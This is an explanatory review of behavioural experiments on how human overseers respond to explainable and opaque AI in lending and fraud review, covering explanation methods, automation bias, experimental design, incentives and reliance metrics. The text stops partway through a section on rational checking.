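# How people who oversee AI financial decisions respond to explainable and opaque systems: the behavioural experiments

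## What an overseer of AI financial decisions does, and what an explanation adds

Banks and other lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default, and often have an employee check the estimate before the decision goes out. Suppose the system shows the employee only "25% risk of default, reject". She can accept the recommendation or override it and approve the loan, but she cannot see why the estimate is 25% rather than 10%.

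Another version of the same screen adds reasons: the applicant has missed payments and carries a lot of debt for his income, though he has held the same job for years. Lenders and regulators often assume that these reasons help the employee check the system better. Behavioural experiments test this by giving comparable people the same AI output, with or without reasons, and recording who accepts it, overrides it or misses a mistake. Most of these experiments concern credit. There is much less evidence on fraud and money-laundering alerts.

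### The job

An overseer here means a person who sees an AI's financial decision or recommendation and can accept or override it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into monitoring for failures and biased outcomes, and intervening, for instance by overwriting a decision. It adopts a list from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues of four things an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene ("causal power"), enough knowledge to recognise a problem ("epistemic access"), control over their own conduct (not being exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. An explanation directly adds only to the overseer's knowledge. It doesn't give a junior reviewer the authority to reverse a rejection or relieve a tired reviewer's exhaustion.

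Overseers also have limited time. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, which leaves under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A loan reviewer with a long queue is in much the same position. She can redo the work herself, which defeats the purpose of the system, or accept some of the output without checking it.

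Experimenters most often imitate loan review, but other oversight jobs differ in which errors the overseer can catch. An analyst who clears fraud or money-laundering alerts reviews transactions that a system has already flagged, and closes or escalates each one. She can correct a false alarm, but she normally never sees a crime that the system failed to flag. Someone who checks an AI's valuation of a house or a share adjusts a number, so he can follow the system partly, while a loan reviewer has to say yes or no. A customer who checks a decision about his own application is a borderline case of an overseer, since he can usually only complain or ask for a review. He also sees only one decision, so he can't learn how often the system errs.

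### Opaque and explainable systems

An opaque AI, or black box, shows the overseer its output without its reasons. The model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even its developers cannot follow, or a bank may run a simple model and display only the score. An explainable AI also shows reasons, which developers can get in two ways. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes models that most users can read directly, such as a small decision tree, from "post-hoc" methods, which use a second procedure to explain a finished model. It also distinguishes "local" explanations, which cover one prediction, from "global" ones, which cover the whole model's behaviour. An overseer reviewing a single case mostly gets local explanations.

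The main kinds look like this for the applicant with the 25% risk, if the lender rejects everyone above 20%:

| Kind of explanation | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Readable model | The full scorecard: so many points for each missed payment, so many for debt, and the cut-off |
| Feature attribution | "Missed payments +12 points, debt relative to income +6, long employment −3" |
| Counterfactual | "Approved if annual income were £8,000 higher" |
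| Similar past cases | Five earlier applicants with nearly the same profile, and whether they repaid |
| Written rationale | "Recent missed payments outweigh the applicant's stable job" |

Which of these suits whom is a design question in its own right. Arya and colleagues work through a bank scenario in which a loan officer wants to know whether a recommendation is justified, and they would show her similar applicants from the past. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and for him they choose a method based on the features of his own profile. They also describe a way to produce written reasons: if past loan officers recorded why they decided as they did, developers can train a model to return a reason in the same language along with each prediction. (Large language models can now write a rationale for almost any output, with problems of their own that a later section takes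 up.)

### How a feature attribution works

A feature attribution states how much each input pushed the output up or down. The usual methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results; the weights in that formula are the explanation. SHAP starts from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. Its contributions always add up to the model's output:

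output = base value + sum of the contributions of all inputs

The base value is the model's average output for a reference group of applicants. Say that it is 10%. The applicant's missed payments add 12 percentage points, his debt relative to income adds 6, and his long employment takes off 3:

10 + 12 + 6 − 3 = 25

(Many real systems do this sum on a logarithmic scale of odds and not in percentage points.)

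To get the 12 points for missed payments, SHAP gives the model its inputs one at a time, measures how much the output changes at each step, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and rises to 20% with missed payments alone, 14% with debt alone, and 28% with both. Missed payments add 10 points if they come first and 14 if they come second, an average of 12. Debt adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 6. Together they add 18 points, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 4 points equally between them.

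The reviewer doesn't see any of this, which can mislead her. If she learns that the missed payments are a clerical error, she may subtract the 12 and conclude that the true risk is 13%. But if the wrong payment record were replaced with an average one, the model would return 11%, which is 10 plus 4 for debt on its own, minus 3.

More basically, an attribution describes the model and does not show that the prediction is right. If the missed payments belong to another man with the same name, SHAP still assigns them 12 points and the total is still 25. The explanation helps the reviewer only when she can compare it with something else she knows, such as a letter in the file or what a missed payment usually means in that trade.

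### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers measure by questionnaire, while reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the overseer's final decision follows the AI (a later section gives the formulas). A reviewer who distrusts a system may still accept everything it recommends when short of time.

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An override is any final decision that departs from the recommendation, and it is productive when it corrects an error. An experimenter needs to know which outputs were wrong to apply these terms, and this is hard to determine in lending. If a predicted 25% risk of default is accurate, three out of four such applicants would repay, so one repaid loan does not show that the model misjudged the risk.

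People who oversee AI decisions can err by rejecting correct advice as well as by accepting incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that people in both samples discounted correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Following AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and found that they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. Neither study is about money, but they show why an experiment has to count both kinds of error.

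Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and neglect contrary evidence or one's own checks. Researchers described it in aviation and in monitoring tasks before the present generation of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises those older studies, which found that people overlooked problems the automation failed to flag and also acted on its wrong advice. A bank employee makes the first mistake by ignoring a suspicious transfer because no alert went off, and a loan reviewer makes the second by passing a mistaken "reject". According to the report, users follow bad advice because they miss the cues that something is wrong, or because they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. A general liking for mental shortcuts makes both more likely.

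*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and was asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand to control where the errors fell. Some participants had to type in the right number whenever they called a figure wrong, while others only had to click. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more errors through.

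Bengio and colleagues report that result, and also that people with favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors, but both findings need some qualification. The participants who had to type also left more of the correct figures alone, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68% against 66% in the raw comparison, and no difference in the regression model). The extra effort made people less likely to change any figure, right or wrong. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the participants had taken. They could not assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that matter for the task.

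Some of the null results are as useful for finance. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which does not fit well with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour. The kind of error did matter a great deal. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. I hesitate to attribute all of the 69% they missed to automation bias.

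 Many participants may have checked the figure with care and simply not known the rule.

Who does the checking probably matters too. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it recruited crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task or no knowledge of it. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from people with no reason to look closely. Loan officers do have a reason, but they also have other applications waiting.

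### Two predictions

On one view, explanations help reviewers find errors. A reviewer who sees only "25%, reject" has nothing to compare with the file. If she also sees that missed payments account for 12 of the 25 points, she can look them up, find that they belong to someone else, and override the rejection.

The rival view is that explanations make wrong output more convincing. Three plausible factors and a sum that adds up make a system look competent even when the underlying data are wrong, and a reviewer looking for a shortcut may accept the reasons without checking them. Reading an explanation also takes effort, and Beck and colleagues' participants corrected less when correction took more work. Beck and colleagues did not test explanations, but they cite a 2024 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations reduced performance even when the AI's suggestions were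 correct.

Both views are compatible with a reviewer accepting more of the AI's correct output when she sees an explanation, but they differ on how she responds to incorrect output. A rise in overall acceptance or trust therefore cannot show which view is right. An experiment has to include some AI errors and compare how often people catch them with and without an explanation.

### The legal duty

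The EU AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk because, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a score can determine access to money, housing and electricity, and can perpetuate discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls "automation bias". The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, so it does not require SHAP or any other form of explanation. Lenders do not have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable, partly because technical standards were late,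 and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the systems whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, systems whose main purpose is fraud detection are not high-risk, and anti-money-laundering systems ordinarily are not either, unless the firm also intends them for assessing creditworthiness.

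## How the experiments are designed

To test whether an explanation helps a reviewer check an AI, an experimenter must first decide which groups of people to compare.

### The arms

An arm is a group of participants who see the same version of the screen. A computer assigns people to arms at random, so apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they see. Studies of explanations use up to four arms. People in the no-AI arm judge each application from the file alone. People in the score-only arm also see the AI's output, and those in the explanation arm see the output and the reasons for it. Some experimenters include a placebo arm, whose members see something that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the case.

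To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs a group of reviewers who see the AI's score without one. Suppose that reviewers without AI get 60% of applications right, while reviewers with a score and an explanation get 76%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the explanation would get 80%, so the whole 16-point gain could come from the recommendation. If reviewers who see only the score get 78%, the explanation made decisions slightly worse.

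| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| No AI against score-only | The effect of the AI's output |
| Score-only against explanation | What the explanation adds, by whatever route |
| Placebo against explanation | What the content of the explanation adds |
| No AI against explanation | The output and the explanation together, with no way to separate them |

Even in an experiment with a score-only arm, an explanation can raise people's accuracy merely by impressing them. When the AI is more accurate than they are, anything that makes them accept more of its output has this effect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this doubt about a group of studies in which explanations improved decisions but people with AI still did worse than the AI alone. Experimenters can reduce the problem by choosing a task on which the AI and unaided people are about equally accurate, as *Explanations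 Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) recommends, because people then gain nothing by accepting everything the AI suggests. They also have to report separately what people did when the AI was wrong.

A placebo arm is useful because extra text can change behaviour whatever it contains. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people agreed with an AI classifier far more often when they saw a placebo explanation than when they saw none. The paper also reports that people learning chess puzzles did better on tests after real explanations than after placebo ones, so content can matter too. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also used a placebo control, but with language models standing in for human readers, so its results are not evidence about people.

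Their design does include a precaution that experiments with people also need. Because their written explanations mentioned the model's accuracy and the feature attributions, they compared these explanations with a condition that already showed both as plain numbers. If a loan explanation mentions that the model is right 85% of the time, the score-only arm needs to show that figure too. Otherwise the accuracy figure, rather than the reasons, could cause a difference between the arms.

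Some experimenters let participants choose whether to open the explanation. This shows who wants one, but people who open it may already be more careful, so their decisions are weak evidence of how the explanation affects them. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a plan in a public registry of economic trials, addresses this by assigning some participants always to see the explanation and others never to see it, while letting others choose.

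### When the AI's output appears

In a one-stage design, participants see the case and the AI's output together. In a two-stage design, they record their own judgement, then see the output, then decide again. Researchers call the two-stage design the judge-advisor system, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as a classic framework in this field. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used it to study loan decisions in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* Their 306 participants read an applicant's profile with eleven features, judged whether the applicant was creditworthy, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction and explanations. At both stages they also named the three features that had mattered most, so the researchers could check whether their reasons changed as well as their answers.

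In a one-stage experiment, if the AI recommends "reject" and the reviewer rejects, researchers can't tell whether she already intended to reject or wanted to approve and gave way. Recording reviewers' judgements before they see the advice lets researchers count how often it changed their minds, and in which direction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers can also use these first judgements to compare people's final decisions with the best result anyone could get by combining their own predictions with the AI's.

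But asking for a first judgement makes people think before they see the advice, which changes how they use it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared asking for a judgement first with showing the AI's advice first. They tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer to do the work, but they rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and they found the AI less useful.

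Results with lay people are mixed. Of the earlier studies that Fogliato and colleagues summarise, one found slightly better predictions when people judged first, one found no difference, and one found less reliance on wrong advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which reviews some of the same literature, also reports that experts who judge first tend to use the AI less, even when it is more accurate than they are.

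A bank that shows its staff the recommendation immediately should therefore be wary of two-stage experiments, which probably understate how much its staff will rely on the system. Also, if people seldom revise their first answer whatever the screen shows, an explanation can make little difference, and a null result may only reflect the procedure.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) obtained unaided judgements in a separate round. Participants diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated figures made of blocks, going through all the cases first without AI and then again with AI in a different order. In pilot studies, people did not notice the repetition. Participants didn't have to commit to an answer just before seeing the advice, but the AI round always came second, so practice may explain some of the change between rounds.

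### The cases and the errors in them

Experimenters can use real past loans or invent applications. Real loans have realistic combinations of income, debt and credit history, and the lender knows whether the borrower repaid. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, started with 2.26 million loans issued through Lending Club, an American platform on which individuals lent money to each other. They kept the 1.33 million that had either defaulted or been fully repaid, and cut the number of features from 150 to six so that lay people could handle them.

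Real outcomes don't establish which recommendations were wrong. A sound loan can default through bad luck, and nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Fraud data have a similar gap, since a transaction that an analyst cleared may have been an undiscovered fraud. Jakubik and colleagues statistically estimated what each decision would have earned and counted the one with the higher estimate as correct, so whether overriding the AI counted as wrong depended on those estimates.

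In a seeded-error design, the experimenter deliberately puts a mistake into the case, for example by feeding the model another person's missed payments when the file shows a clean record. The experimenter therefore knows that the recommendation rests on false information. However, invented mistakes may be easier to spot than those real systems make, or different in kind.

The experimenter also decides how many outputs will be wrong. Jakubik and colleagues gave each participant 12 applications and made the AI wrong on four, with two mistaken approvals and two mistaken rejections. Their model was about 85% accurate on the full data, so they more than doubled its error rate. Johnson used 12 wrong outputs in 40. Participants practised beforehand, and in the loan experiment one of the three practice recommendations was wrong, so people started the test knowing the AI made mistakes.

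Someone who monitors a working system may see one error in 50 cases, or fewer. After a long run of correct recommendations, she has less reason to expect the next one to be wrong and may well stop looking closely, which would not be irrational. If she judges 80% of applications correctly on her own, replacing the AI's decisions with hers improves accuracy when the AI is right 67% of the time and reduces it when the AI is right 98% of the time. When the AI is that accurate, she needs a quick way to pick out the few cases that deserve attention. An explanation might provide one, or she might stop reading explanations by the thirtieth case. An experiment with 12 applications and four errors cannot show which would happen. Beck and colleagues found no effect of whether the first three emissions figures were right or wrong, but three is too short a run to help much with this question.

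Experimenters have a practical reason for using so many errors. Only the wrong outputs provide information about over-reliance, and the number needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that people catch in the two arms. (The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.) To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, each arm needs about 384 wrong outputs. With four errors per person that means 96 people per arm. With 12 applications and one error in 50, the average participant sees 0.24 errors, and each arm needs about 1,600 people. Both numbers are too low in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

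Jakubik and colleagues divided 121 people among three groups in what they described as a pilot study. Participants who saw no explanation accepted 62% of the wrong recommendations, and those who saw the predicted profit or loss from each decision accepted 71%. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

### What is at stake for the participant

Participants in an experiment don't have to answer for approving a bad loan, as a loan officer might, so experimenters use pay to make the decision matter to them. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Of the 88 studies that described their pay, 52 offered a bonus, usually for performance, and the rest paid only a base amount. (The review puts the base-only group at 41, but its other totals imply 36.)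 Only 12 of the 97 discussed how pay might have affected the results.

Under a flat fee, the participant who finishes fastest earns the most per hour. An accuracy bonus gives people a reason to try, but Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that it can still make over-reliance the rational choice. In their model a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. A correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working it out costs effort worth λ. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, she does better by accepting whenever

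P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Jakubik and colleagues paid participants $1.50 plus 4 cents for each correct decision, with no penalty for errors. If the effort of checking an application is worth 1 cent to a participant, checking is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 1 ÷ 4, or 25 percentage points. Someone who would be right 85% of the time alone should then accept the answers of an AI that is right only 60% of the time. A reward of 40 cents would shrink the gap to 2.5 points. On this model, an explanation can help by making checking easier or do harm by adding to the reading, and either effect could be the larger one when bonuses are very small.

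In an experiment with 180 participants who classified distorted photographs, Holstein and colleagues also lowered the basic reward and added a bonus for correct answers that people worked out themselves. Over-reliance fell when the bonus applied only to images where the AI was unsure, but when it applied to every image, people sacrificed accuracy to earn it.

Larger stakes don't reliably produce better checking. Johnson told some participants that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%, and that the disease was life-threatening. Others were told that they could lose £1.50 if their accuracy fell below 75%, and that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group took longer over decisions with AI support and followed more of its wrong advice. The analysis covered only 52 people, and the bonus, the threshold and the severity of the disease all changed together, so it is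 hard to know which mattered.

An accuracy bonus also penalises participants equally for approving a bad loan and for turning away a good customer, although lenders don't consider these mistakes equally serious. If a bad loan costs k times as much as turning away a good applicant, the lender should reject when the risk of default exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k). A cut-off of 20% therefore implies that a bad loan is four times as costly. For a participant paid only for accuracy, k = 1, so she should reject only when the risk exceeds 50%. If she sees "25%, reject" and approves the loan, she may be responding correctly to her own incentives, but the experimenter records a failure to follow correct advice. Penalising a bad loan four times as heavily as a lost good customer would remove this conflict.

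Tying participants' pay to loan repayment most closely imitates a lender's position. Chan planned to have 2,500 participants decide whether a private lender should grant one or two real loans of $10,000. Only half would earn money according to whether the borrowers repaid. The registry entry lists no results. Pay tied to repayment is realistic but noisy, because a careful decision can still lose money if a good applicant falls ill.

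### Who takes part

Online workers are cheap and available by the thousand, which matters when errors are rare. Students are also easy to recruit and may know the vocabulary of lending, but few of them have been responsible for a bad loan. Professionals know what a suspicious file looks like, but far fewer of them are available to take part. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

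The same review counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on familiar work. The studies that found bias include five of crowd workers, two of people with relevant training doing tasks outside their jobs, such as labelling medical articles by topic, and three of experts doing realistic tasks. The evidence of bias was much weaker in those last three.

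The review's explanation, that many participants had no reason to check carefully, is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. The list of nine includes one study twice, and the three groups add up to ten. More seriously, the pattern comes from comparing separate studies, which also differed in the AI's accuracy, the share of errors and the way researchers measured bias. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a present fact and may by itself encourage reliance on the AI. Expertise, realism and motivation also tend to occur together, so the comparison cannot show which of them protects people.

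Experts over-rely on AI even in familiar work. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study gained little from seeing a more accurate AI's findings immediately, because they also followed its mistakes. None of the thirteen studies appears to concern finance. A direct test would give loan officers and online workers the same loan files, the same errors and the same pay.

### A model experiment

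The following hypothetical experiment would test whether a feature attribution helps loan officers catch wrong recommendations.

The experimenters recruit 150 loan officers from several lenders. Within each lender a computer assigns them at random, in equal numbers, to three arms. Everyone sees the application file, the predicted risk and the recommendation at the same time, as they would at work. The score-only arm sees nothing else. The attribution arm also sees the SHAP contributions for that applicant. The placebo arm sees a paragraph of similar length stating that the score reflects payment history, debt, income and employment, with the same wording for every applicant. (Contributions borrowed from another applicant would be a poor placebo here, since they could contradict the file and look like an error.)

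Each officer reviews 120 closed applications in two hours, in random order, and approves or rejects each one. Every application has a correct and a faulty version, and the computer picks 12 for each officer to see in the faulty version, so an unusually hard application appears with an error for some officers and without it for others. In six of the 12, a wrong entry has reached the model, such as a monthly income recorded as an annual one. In the other six, the file contains a decisive fact that the model has no input for, such as a letter about the applicant's redundancy. Each set of six contains three mistaken approvals and three mistaken rejections. An attribution can expose a wrong entry, but it cannot reveal a fact the model never received and might draw attention away from it.

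Before the experiment, a panel of senior credit officers agrees on the right decision for every version. A separate group works through the files without AI to confirm that people can find the errors. The error rate is set at one in ten so that most recommendations deserve acceptance but there are still enough errors to produce measurable results.

Officers receive their normal hourly pay and a bonus account of £60. They lose £4 for each applicant they wrongly approve and £1 for each they wrongly reject, which matches a 20% cut-off. Someone who accepts every recommendation loses £30, half the bonus.

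The experimenters preregister the study by publishing the hypothesis, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis plan before collecting data, so that they cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards. Officers must pass a comprehension test before the computer assigns them to an arm. The primary outcome is the share of the 12 wrong recommendations that officers override, compared between the attribution and score-only arms. The experimenters analyse it with a logistic regression that accounts for differences between officers and between applications. Secondary outcomes are overrides of correct recommendations, the comparison with the placebo arm, results for each type of error, and time per case.

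If officers who see only the score catch 40% of the errors, detecting a rise to 55% takes about 170 wrong outputs per arm. Each officer reviews 12 wrong outputs, so if decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.2, which a pilot would have to check, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, to about 544. That takes 46 officers per arm, so recruiting 50 leaves a small margin.

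If officers who see attributions override more of the wrong recommendations and no more of the correct ones, the explanation has helped them tell the two apart. If they override more of both, it has only made them more suspicious. If officers in the placebo arm improve just as much, the content of the reasons did not cause the improvement. If officers who see attributions catch fewer errors than those who see only the score, the explanation has made the wrong recommendations more convincing.

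## How trust, reliance and automation bias are measured

Take a simpler experiment, in which two groups of reviewers go through the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20. One group sees only the AI's output, and the other also sees an explanation. Suppose the results are these:

| | Score only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
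| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 13 |
| Agreement rate | 82% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 85% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 65% |

An experimenter could report from this table that the explanation helped or that it did harm, depending on the measure.

### Agreement, accuracy and cost

The last four rows use these formulas:

- agreement rate = decisions that match the AI's output ÷ all decisions
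- accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions
- under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs
- over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

The agreement rate shows that reviewers followed the AI more when they saw the explanation, but it doesn't show whether they were right to do so. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation without reading it scores 100%. Two people who never consult each other will also agree much of the time if both are usually right.

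Accuracy rose by three points only because right outputs far outnumbered wrong ones. Reviewers with the explanation accepted six more right outputs and three more wrong ones. If the AI had been wrong in 40 cases and reviewers had accepted the same shares of right and wrong outputs, accuracy would have fallen from 74% to 72.5%. The two groups would be equally accurate if a third of the outputs were wrong, the share that Jakubik and colleagues used in their loan experiment. The same behaviour can therefore look like a gain or a loss depending on how many errors the experimenter included.

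Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If missing an error costs ten times as much as rejecting a right output (a false alarm), the totals are:

score only: 10 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 108

with explanation: 13 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 132

In this example, the more accurate group did more damage, and the explanation is worth having only if a missed error costs less than twice as much as a false alarm.

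Real data show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This measure counts following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice together. But participants overrode 40.0% of the incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

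*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because they used an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. If over-reliance falls and under-reliance isn't reported, readers can't tell whether participants became better at judging the AI's advice or just more suspicious of it.

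### What the reviewer would have decided anyway

In a two-stage experiment, researchers can separate reviewers' own mistakes from the ones the AI led them into.

Suppose that reviewers in both groups would get 74 of the 100 cases right on their own. Their first answers differ from the AI's output in 34 cases. In 20 of those the AI is right, and in 14 the reviewer is. Suppose also that nobody changes an answer with which the AI agrees. The final decisions in the table above then break down like this:

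| First answer and AI output | Cases | Score only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 kept | 60 kept |
| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 20 | 12 switched | 18 switched |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 14 | 4 switched | 7 switched |
| Both wrong | 6 | 6 kept | 6 kept |

The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer moves to the AI's answer. It rises from 16 of 34 (47%) to 25 of 34 (74%). Unlike the agreement rate, it excludes coincidental agreement, but neither rate measures whether the reviewer was right to adopt the AI's answer.

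In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that split the disagreements by who was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right output ÷ cases where the reviewer was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the reviewer was right and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 90%, and relative self-reliance falls from 71% to 50%. The over-reliance rate includes ten wrong outputs that the score-only group accepted. In six of these cases the reviewers had already made the same mistake, so the AI misled them in only four.

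Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, so they would miss the benefit of an explanation that exposed a shared error. They also require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which itself makes people less willing to change their answer. According to Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Schemmer and colleagues found that feature attributions increased relative AI reliance but made no significant difference to relative self-reliance. Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, with 274 participants, found that attributions, examples or both together did not improve any reliance measure, and that people relied more on incorrect advice when the explanation included examples.

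They also describe a ratio that Cabitza and colleagues call automation bias. If D is the number of right answers that reviewers gave up for a wrong output, K the number they kept against one, and N the number of all cases, then

automation bias = [D ÷ (N − D)] × [(N − K) ÷ K]

The score-only group scores 0.375 (D = 4, K = 10) and the explanation group scores 1 (D = 7, K = 7). A ratio above 1 means that the AI's wrong advice prevails more often than it fails. The ratio's name is misleading because the ratio includes every abandoned right answer, even those that a careful reviewer gave up for good reasons.

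When the judgement is a number, researchers measure how far the person moved. A reviewer estimates a 20% risk of default, sees the AI's 40%, and settles on 35%:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) = (35 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means that the overseer ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, and can give extreme values when the two are close. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group copied the AI and half ignored it. The weight also doesn't show whether she was right to move. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated and each average out to zero, the best weight is her mean squared error divided by the sum of hers and the AI's. For example, if her mean squared error is three times the AI's, the best weight is 0.75.

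### Signal detection

Reviewers can become more accurate by getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or by changing how much evidence they need before rejecting one. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies that measure only accuracy and agreement miss the second.

Count the rejection of a wrong output as a hit and the rejection of a right output as a false alarm. Then

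d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. (50% becomes 0, 35% becomes −0.39, 10% becomes −1.28 and 2.5% becomes −1.96.) The sensitivity d′ is 0 for someone who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all, and grows as she separates them better. The criterion c is positive for someone who leans towards accepting and negative for someone who leans towards rejecting.

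| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| With explanation | 35% | 2.5% | 1.57 | 1.17 |

On these figures, reviewers who saw the explanation were somewhat better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones (a higher d′), but they needed much stronger evidence before they rejected one. The second effect outweighed the first, so they caught fewer errors. A bank with these results might keep the explanation and try to make its reviewers more willing to reject outputs, for instance by changing their instructions. If d′ had fallen, the bank would have reason to change the explanation itself.

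The sign of c depends on which response is coded as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit, so a negative c in that paper means a tendency to accept advice.

The difference in d′ calls for caution. The formulas assume that reviewers' impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, d′ can change even when only the criterion has moved. If the table came from one reviewer in each group, the difference of 0.29 would also have a standard error of about 0.54, so it could easily be due to chance. A reviewer who catches every error has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses the standard correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5) ÷ n. With four wrong outputs per person, a perfect hit rate becomes 87.5%.

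### What a rational overseer would do

As in Holstein and colleagues' model, a reviewer can have good reason to accept an output unchecked. Put in terms of losses, a rational overseer checks an output when

chance that it is wrong × loss that checking would avoid > cost of checking

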